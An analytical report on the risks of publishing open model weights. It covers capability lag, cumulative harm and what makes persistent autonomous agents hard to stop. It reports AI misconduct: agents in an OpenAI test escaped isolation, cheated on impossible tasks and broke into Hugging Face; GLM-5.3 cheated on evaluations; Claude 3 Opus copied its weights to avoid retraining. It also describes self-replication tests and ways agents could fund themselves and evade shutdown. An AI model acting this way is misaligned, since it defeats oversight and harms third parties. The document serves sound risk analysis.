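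Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new and they can act on it. Software flaws often meet both conditions. A company can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to customers automatically, so many security researchers give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. One of the Brown University students who had replicated GPT-2 cited this practice when criticising OpenAI's long delay, noting that researchers often waited only about a month before publishing a software flaw.

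Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed this reasoning too readily. In 2003 a researcher published how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key, which couldn't be done over the internet. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Harmful uses of AI often exploit social habits, which are also difficult to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice.

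They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This judgment was about AI research in general and predates models that can find software flaws on a large scale. Such a model may help defenders a great deal if they can use it to fix their software before attackers use it to break in.

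Even then, patching is less effective against a model than against a single exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. An exploit is harmless once everyone has installed the patch, however many copies exist, but a model that can look for flaws may find another. Defenders have to remove every flaw the model can find and use, or stop it from reaching their systems. A large software company may be able to do this, but a hospital with old equipment is less likely to manage it.

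Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They propose that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This keeps everyone from publishing just because they expect others to. But a developer can't make the whole field follow its decision, so the rule is more useful for writing common standards than for predicting what one company's restraint would achieve.

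### The H5N1 papers

Biologists have already had to decide whether to hold back part of a paper. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

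US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication, though the board had no legal power to block them. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Authorised researchers would still get the full methods, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. This plan resembled the structured access that Shevlane later proposed for AI models.

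Epstein (2025) reports in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to pause this type of research for 60 days. The pause eventually lasted about a year. In March the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It recommended full publication of both, one by a unanimous vote and the other by 12 to 6.

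*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the board had justified its first recommendation by saying that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. That judgment is about danger, and it would apply even if people could take the information back. Permanence explains why the review came before publication. If a journal could make its readers forget a dangerous method, the board could have let it publish the papers and then watched for trouble.

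In 2013, the US government moved its scrutiny to an earlier stage by requiring officials to review certain H5N1 experiments before funding them. The experiments had to meet seven conditions, including that the altered virus could arise in nature and that the researchers expected to share their results widely. The government was trying to avoid paying for findings that nobody could safely publish. An AI developer can similarly decide before training which dangerous subjects to leave out of the data.

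The H5N1 case undermines the claim that science never treats publication as a step needing special care. It offers weaker support for prohibiting open weights, because the board eventually recommended full publication. Such reviews were also rare, and the policies that Epstein traces up to 2024 applied only to government-funded research.

### Papers, exploits, datasets and weights

The same five questions help show what weights have in common with other publications and what they add. The answers are typical, but individual cases vary.

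| Question | Scientific paper | Software exploit | Dataset | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a copy cost? | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Little, apart from storage | Little, apart from storage |
| How much skill does a user need? | Often a great deal | Little, if the code is ready to run | Enough to analyse it or train a model | Little to ask questions, more to run a large model or do laboratory work |
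| Can defenders fix the weakness it exploits? | It depends on the subject | Usually, with a patch | It depends on the use | It depends on the use, and fixing one weakness may leave others |
| How soon does it become obsolete? | Slowly, if the finding is correct | Quickly, once people install the patch | Slowly for facts about nature, faster for current events | Newer models overtake it, but it keeps its abilities |
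| Can it act when someone runs it? | No | Yes, in the way its author programmed | No | Yes, if software connects it to tools, and it can adapt its steps |

All four are easy to copy and practically impossible to recall once they have spread, so the first row gives no reason to treat weights differently.

Weights differ from most published knowledge because a capable model can do some of the work itself, and can keep doing it against new targets after defenders have fixed the old ones. An exploit can also do work when someone runs it, but it usually loses its value once its target changes. A correct paper stays useful for decades, but its readers have to do the work.

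The difference between weights and published knowledge is one of degree. A small model that writes clumsy phishing emails adds little to what its user could already do. A biology model may give excellent advice to someone who still can't grow cells. A model that can attack networks from start to finish comes much closer to a permanent, ready-made capability, provided its user has the hardware to run it and defenders have not closed every route it can use. Some papers are also more dangerous than most models, so a developer can't decide how cautious to be just from the fact that it is releasing weights.

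The permanence of copies is therefore not enough to support the third premise of the case for caution, that an irreversible step calls for stronger evidence of safety when harms may come to light late. A developer also has to ask which harmful tasks the model could do for people who couldn't do them with a paper, and how long those tasks will continue to work. The more the model can do for an unskilled user, and the harder it is for defenders to respond, the more evidence the developer needs before publishing the weights.

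## How long a release adds risk before equivalent models appear

A permanent release may add risk for only a short time. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is better at hacking than any other open-weight model, and a rival publishes an equally good one five months later. The first model's weights stay in circulation, and some people may keep using them, but attackers can now get the same help elsewhere. If the rival would have published anyway, the first release adds harm only during those five months.

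### Adding up the months

The harm due to one release is a sum:

added harm = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T

Here h₁ is the harm in the first month after the release minus the harm there would have been without it, h₂ is the same difference for the second month, and so on. T is the number of months until somebody would have published an equivalent model anyway. The sum applies marginal risk over time.

Recent events suggest a realistic value for T. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. The model could write complete exploits without human help. At the end of August, nearly five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The Anthropic paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026)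 found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind.

If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, T would therefore have been about five months. If the release had caused 2 units of extra harm a month, an invented figure, the added harm would have been about 10 units.

If nobody else would ever have published such a model, the extra harm would continue, reaching 240 units after ten years. But defences would probably improve. If they cut the monthly harm by 5% each month, the total would level off at 40 units, compared with about 9 in the five-month case. The weights cannot be recalled in either case, but the release does more than four times as much harm if nobody else was going to publish.

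T is hard to know even afterwards. Other developers can study published weights and build on them, so a release may speed up the arrival of the equivalent model that seems to end its added risk. If a rival developer produced that model after five months but would have needed a year without the weights, T is twelve months.

Some harm also continues after the interval ends. If a terrorist uses the model to make a virus in the third month, the virus will keep spreading after an equivalent model appears. The figure for each month therefore has to include all later damage from what people did with the model that month.

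### How researchers measure the lag

For a company considering whether to publish the best closed model, T is roughly the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Researchers usually estimate this lag by taking the best open-weight model, finding the first closed model that did equally well, and counting the time between the two releases.

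In July 2026, AISI compared the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with those of closed models. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the result from the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

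The research group Epoch AI measures models' general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months from January to May 2026. This rule favours open-weight models when scores are close, and a stricter one would have given six months.

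Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates for different periods and skills. Similar comparisons include CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The most recent general estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, was 93 days behind.

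| Source | What it compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | July 2026 | About 4 months |
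| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | About 3 months |

These figures may understate the real gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. It also notes that leading companies don't always release their best closed models, so the comparison leaves those out. High scores can also come from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this when the security company Irregular tested it.

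Trends in the lag are even less reliable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests for models of every period, because each test is a product of its time. For example, an old test can't show a gap once every good model passes it. *Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3, but the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, using a different index from the same company.

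A developer that already makes the best open-weight model needs a different estimate, because T for its next release depends on how soon another open-weight model will catch up. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another Chinese developer could be less far behind, so three months is only a rough estimate of how long the public would have waited for an equivalent model if Moonshot had kept Kimi private.

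### What defenders did with five months

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Project Glasswing is a good test of how much they can do in that time.

Big software companies found flaws quickly. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier.

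Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, fixed flaws much more slowly. By May 22 Anthropic had told their maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and 75 had been patched. Anthropic expected more patches to follow, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and its count probably missed some existing patches. But it acknowledged that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) was more sceptical, calling the data "fishy" and criticising Anthropic for withholding details.

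The backlog remained when the project was nearly five months old, around the time GLM-5.3 came out. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, still under 2% of the total. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. The total overstates the danger, because some findings are false alarms or minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Even so, about nine-tenths of the findings had not reached the ledger.

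A patch doesn't protect users until it reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. The model identified the flaws behind the fixes and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attack took 12 hours to build, while Firefox ships updates weekly.

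The same experiments also show how open weights can help defenders. GLM-5.3 found another, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them.

A developer can give defenders extra time by delaying the release of the weights. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggested requiring such a delay if open models caught up with closed ones, so that people could build the new model into their defences first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would voluntarily hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls and gave selected security partners access. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. The delay was therefore long enough to fix a flaw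 that somebody had already reported, but not to find thousands of flaws and get the fixes to users.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

Defenders would not have to finish in time if governments stepped in before the worst attacks. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that governments probably will. He put open-weight models about six months behind closed ones. If closed systems behaved as intended but open-weight ones were dangerous, the closed systems would have that long to warn people and prepare for the danger. He also thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened. Campaigning for early restrictions would then be worthwhile only if waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

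Alexander thinks governments can wait to deal with hacking by criminals using open-weight models. The criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He similarly argues that AI will make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and the government would then panic and act.

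A ban imposed after a first attack can't recall the model used in it, or any other model that is already public. Waiting for an attack is safe only if those models can't be used for something much worse. AISI found that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, so the next open-weight model may be much more dangerous than the last.

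Alexander himself raises another problem, that bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may attempt it while AI is still only slightly helpful. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose serious attempts happen at random, once every two years on average. If each doubling took four months, all nine would take three years, with about a 22% chance of no attempt in that time. If each took one month, all nine would take nine months, and the chance would be about 69%. Alexander answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get the government's attention.

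That answer depends on what a government does after a wave of hacking. If it only imposed rules on software security, people could still publish models that help with biology. An American ban on publishing weights would also do little to restrain developers in China. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. This fits Alexander's view that governments avoid acting early, but it doesn't show that they would act effectively later.

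Alexander makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that tried to take control, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready, leaving no small early attack to learn from. The warning-time argument is therefore strongest for frequent harms that grow gradually, such as fraud and ordinary hacking, and weakest for a pandemic or a hidden takeover, where the first visible harm could already be catastrophic.

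### Small steps and a rising total

Governments may also miss a danger that builds up over many releases. In a hypothetical case, six developers publish one model each, five months apart, and each model adds 2 units of monthly harm to what earlier models already allow. Each developer correctly reasons that if it alone held back, it would prevent this added harm only until the next release, five months later. It therefore attributes 2 × 5 = 10 units of harm to its own release and may consider that acceptable.

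After the sixth release, harm reaches 12 units a month. Total harm over the 30 months is 210 units, but the six developers have counted only 60 between them. Nobody counts the other 150, because each developer treats them as harm that would have happened anyway. This is the rising-baseline objection to judging a release only by its marginal risk.

Irreversibility makes the problem worse because a government alarmed after the fourth release could try to prevent the fifth but could not withdraw the first four. Harm would continue at 8 units a month until defences improved. A developer could show the build-up by also comparing its model with what was available on a fixed earlier date. The sixth developer would then report an increase of 12 units a month.

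This kind of growth can go unnoticed when the lag is steady. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that openly available models had become better at hacking, while the gap between them and closed models had broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones.

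The usual reply is that a single developer can do little to reduce the total. In the example, a developer that withheld its weights would prevent 10 of the 210 units and give up all the benefits of releasing them. Preventing the rest would require an agreement among all six developers.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. But attackers could already download GLM-5.3, so the reduction helped only to the extent that the unreduced model would have been better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits.

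*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if the United States abandoned open weights, people elsewhere would use Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards. If both countries had advanced open-weight models, they could make comparable commitments, and China would have less reason to see American proposals as an attempt to hold it back.

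This is a good argument for common rules, but Hedlin's plan would also put more capable models into circulation before any agreement existed. If their safeguards were as easy to remove as today's, the subsidies would raise the baseline further.

The reply also assumes that rivals are close behind. A developer that is years ahead, or the only one willing to publish, can prevent nearly all of the added harm by withholding its weights. If rivals lag by three to seven months, withholding the leader's weights mostly delays the harm, and the benefit depends on how quickly defenders can use the extra time.

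## What irreversibility changes for persistent autonomous agents

Most misuse of a model ends when the person behind it gives up or goes to prison, but a persistent autonomous agent can keep running without that person. If it causes harm, someone else has to stop it, and how easily they can do so depends largely on where its model runs.

### One forgotten agent on two kinds of model

Suppose a small business owner sets up an agent to find customers. It searches online for contact details, writes to people, answers their replies and pays for the services it needs from a prepaid balance. The business fails and the owner forgets about the agent, which keeps writing to people long after they have asked it to stop.

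The agent's two main parts are a model, which does the reasoning, and an ordinary program, often called a harness, which connects the model to the outside world. The harness describes the current situation to the model, carries out the action the model chooses and reports the result, then starts again. The harness can't choose an action without the model.

If the model is hosted, every round of this cycle includes a request to the provider's servers. Once the provider closes the account, the harness receives an error message instead of the next action, wherever it is running. If the agent had copied its harness to five rented machines in three countries, closing their shared account would cut all five off from the model.

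If a provider cut off an agent's access to its model, some activity could continue, such as emails the agent had already scheduled. The harness might also have access to a second model. *Personality self-replicators* describes this kind of agent, which consists of a few text files and an open-source harness and uses whatever model it can reach for reasoning. Such an agent can spread by copying the text files, which is much easier than stealing a leading model's weights. If it lost one provider, it could switch to another, or to an open-weight model on a machine it could use.

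Suppose the forgotten agent runs on downloaded weights. It sends no requests to the model's developer, so the developer can't stop it by cutting off access. Somebody has to find the machine and switch it off. If the agent has copied its weights and harness to five other machines, somebody has to find those too, because any copy they miss can keep working and may make more.

### Who can still stop an agent that has its own weights

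The agent still needs a machine, electricity and usually money, and it acts through accounts that other companies control. Each of these gives somebody a way to stop or limit it.

| Means | How it works | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | They switch off the rented machine | They may not know what it is running, and copies elsewhere continue |
| Payment | Banks and payment companies freeze the money that pays the rent | The agent may hold cryptocurrency or run on a machine it doesn't pay for |
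| Account closures | Email services, marketplaces and other sites shut the agent out | The agent keeps running and may open new accounts |
| Hardware needs | The largest models can't run without many data-centre chips | Smaller models need only one chip or a good home computer |
| Law enforcement | Police seize machines, and courts order companies to act | They have to locate the machines, which may be in a country that won't help |

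Cloud companies can stop the agent fastest, but a company that rents out bare machines may notice only that its chips are busy. A company that runs the model for customers keeps some of the control that the provider of a closed model has.

Money matters if nobody is paying the agent's bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out when an agent can support itself:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

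E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the model, using other tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. An agent whose revenue doesn't cover these costs eventually runs out of money. Even an agent that covers them can be stopped at any moment by shutting down its machine.

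An agent running on a small model would need little income to pay for its hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a single A100, a data-centre chip that can run a fairly capable open-weight model, at $1 to $2 an hour. The agent would therefore have to earn about $24 to $48 a day, plus its other costs. At the paper's price for H100s, the eighteen chips that Kimi K3 needs would cost roughly $1,100 to $1,700 a day.

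Hosted systems don't have a perfect off switch either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull." Companies are therefore building several layers of defence to detect suspicious agents, stop them and shut down the resources they depend on. A provider can build all these layers into its own service, but with open weights, every company whose machines might run the agent would have to build its own defences.

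### What a release makes permanent

Publishing a model's weights does not make any running agent permanent. A forgotten agent still stops if its only machine breaks or its prepaid balance runs out.

The ability to start such agents is permanent. Anyone who has kept the weights can start a new agent next week or in ten years. If they have also kept an old agent's files, they can restart it roughly where it left off. Police who shut down a thousand agents would end the harm those agents were doing, but would not reduce the number people could start the next day.

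New agents also inherit the model's flaws. Suppose researchers discover that a model tends to ignore requests to stop once it has nearly finished a task. If the weights are public, each operator has to install any correction, and no one will install it on an agent that has been forgotten. The harm from a rare flaw then depends partly on how long people keep running the model.

The third lasting effect is that an agent running on released weights doesn't depend on any provider. This would protect a company's warehouse agent from an order like the one that disabled Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it also protects an agent that ought to stop from being shut down that way.

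Better shutdown procedures can limit what a running agent does, but they don't fix flaws in the weights. A developer has to look for those flaws before release, including ones that appear only when the model acts for days with real tools. Testing the model's answers to single questions would miss many of them.

### Whether agents can copy and sustain themselves

METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. The following year, AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that divides the skills needed for replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and remaining there.

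Air and colleagues report that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the benchmark scored each skill separately, so a good result did not show that a model could complete the whole process of replicating itself. AISI later found that models were improving at several of these skills, though only in simplified, controlled environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get new computing resources and keep access to them.

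In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade, a research group, published an end-to-end test of the process. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy an open-weight model and its harness onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed models, which had no access to their own weights, copied Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-122B.

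| Model | Type | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 47 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 36 | 81% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124, but people can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

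The copies could sometimes repeat the process. When the researchers started from a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, it produced another working copy in 9% of runs, and the next generation did so in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after one initial instruction from a person. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

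The test was much easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model where to find it. They also provided suitable chips, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable.

The results for closed models also matter for release decisions, because a company that keeps its own weights private may still have agents that can install another developer's published model on a new machine. If the company shut down the original agent, the new one would keep running. In some runs, the agent downloaded the open-weight model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. Removing the model from Hugging Face would have blocked the download, but not the direct copy.

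All the open-weight models in this test were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release. Other developers may not run such a test before releasing a model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds for one level of its safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. Their October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had opposing findings. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which excludes most of the models Air and colleagues tested.

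Uuk and colleagues add that fully realistic evidence on the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to collect responsibly. The most realistic test of a self-copying agent would be to release one onto the internet, and the researchers might then be unable to get it back. A developer deciding whether to publish weights will therefore probably have to rely on simplified tests.

A model that can replicate itself may also not do so without instructions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental replication, but a criminal can tell an agent to copy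 itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents escaping their operator's control involved closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. It launched tens of thousands of agents in environments meant to isolate them from one another and the internet.

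METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that OpenAI did not realise were impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test would score them. METR found that the agents often recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

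In its technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a tool for distributing software. They then used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and 13 they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR thinks an external process probably killed them, but it did not check the ends of their records to confirm this and does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and informed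 law enforcement.

OpenAI noticed something wrong only on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected agents attacking its own research network. The next day it found evidence linking its models to the break-in at Hugging Face. It had missed an earlier opportunity on June 27, when the same tool flagged agents in a previous run of the test. The staff on call had advised that there was no need to stop that run.

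The power to switch off a model is therefore useful only if someone notices a problem and decides to act. Outsiders also have to know whose model is involved. Three days after locking the agents out, Hugging Face still couldn't tell whether they were using a hosted model or an open-weight one, so it didn't know which provider to ask for help. The same problem arose in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

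Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the tests, and by July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked away their weights. A developer gives up this kind of control by publishing weights. Even with everything on its own systems, OpenAI later found one more version, which it shut down on July 29.

If the research model had been open-weight, Hugging Face could have locked the agents out in the same way, and OpenAI could have stopped the ones it was running. But OpenAI had trained the model to be highly persistent, and it could not have withdrawn other people's copies, which they could have kept using to build agents with that tendency.

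Stopping agents also doesn't undo what they have already done. On July 19, a different OpenAI model regained administrator access to an internal system using secret keys earlier agents had left behind. Somebody has to clean up such material whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

Hugging Face reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 helped it investigate the attack, but not that the model stopped it. Staff ran the model on the company's own machines because hosted models' filters had blocked the attack commands they needed to analyse. AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in those records from being sent outside the company during the analysis.

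Afterwards, OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted cybersecurity users access to its models. Such a programme can solve the problem of refusals, but a company that wants to keep sensitive records on its own machines still needs a model it can run there.

### Whether such agents would be few, poor and soon outclassed

A sceptic can accept that nobody can recall released weights and still expect self-running agents to remain a minor nuisance, because there would be few of them, they would struggle to pay for good models, and defenders would soon have better models. Even *Personality self-replicators*, which warns that such agents could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses, says they are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

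The number of agents would grow by self-copying only if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before somebody stopped it. At the 9% success rate for the second generation in the Palisade test, each copy would have to attack at least twelve suitable machines. At 33%, it would have to attack at least four. Finding that many exposed machines with the right chips would be hard today, and real machines usually have better defences than those in the test.

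But agents can become numerous without copying themselves. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for a single test. A government or a rich criminal group could also start a large number, using open-weight models and rented machines. The number would depend on its budget, and it could replace agents as quickly as the authorities shut them down.

Agents' lack of money is a better reason for doubt. An agent that earns $50 a day can rent a chip to run a small model but not the machines needed to run Kimi K3, so the agents with the least money would usually have the weakest reasoning. Agents that steal computing power avoid the rent, but they give the machine's owner a reason to look for them, since they take up expensive chips and may have to move very large files.

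The owner may not notice the agent soon enough. Each copy in the Palisade test took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. An agent that found enough easy targets could therefore spread widely before most victims noticed, even if better-defended companies stopped it at once.

Defenders using the best closed models have a lead of several months in hacking over open-weight models, as measured by AISI. A forgotten agent that kept its original model would fall further behind every year. But an agent with a working operator, or one able to update itself, could switch to a better open-weight model whenever somebody published one. Each release could therefore improve agents already running, as well as enable new ones.

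The sceptical view is most convincing for agents that nobody maintains, which have to find their own money and machines. Current evidence suggests that most would fail. The view is much less convincing for agents that people deliberately maintain, because those people can pay the bills, replace lost machines and install newer weights.

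## How rare agent failures add up over indefinite availability

An agent may do something seriously harmful so rarely that its developer never sees it in testing. If the model is hosted, the developer can retire it after a couple of years, perhaps before the failure ever occurs. If the weights are public, people can keep running the agent for decades. One argument for caution is that this extra time makes even a very rare failure likely. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion follows only if people keep using the model.

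### From one run to many

If an agent has a probability *p* of failing in any one run, it has a probability 1 − *p* of not failing. To get through *N* independent runs without a failure, it has to succeed every time, so:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When the probability *p* of a failure in a single run is one in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once is 0.1% in a thousand test runs and 63% in a million runs.

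Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe this as a general problem with testing. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send popular models billions a day. Some queries are also much more likely than others to cause a failure, so the researchers give each query its own probability:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_N)

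Researchers measured how the risk from the most dangerous queries grew as they sampled more queries, then extended the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is useful accuracy for a hundredfold extrapolation, but forecasting decades of use could require a far larger one.

For agents that run continuously, it is easier to count time than runs. One agent running for one year is an agent-year. If *r* is the number of failures per agent-year, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the average numbers of agents running in each year, then:

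expected failures = *r* × (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T)

When failures are rare and independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected failures), where e is about 2.718.

### A worked example

If an agent has one serious failure per million agent-years and people run 100,000 copies of it, they should expect 0.1 failures a year. The total over time depends on how many copies people keep running. In the rows with declining use, the number of agents falls smoothly from 100,000 at launch.

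| How people use the model | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Steady use for two years, then retirement | 0.2 | 18% |
| Steady use for twenty years | 2 | 86% |
| Use halves every year, with retirement after two years | 0.108 | 10% |
| Use halves every year, with no retirement | 0.144 | 13% |

If use is steady, retiring the model after two years prevents 90% of the failures expected over twenty years. If use halves every year, retiring it then prevents only 25% of them, because most of the use has happened by then. Because each year also adds half as much risk as the one before, the total chance of a failure never rises above about 13%, however long the weights remain available.

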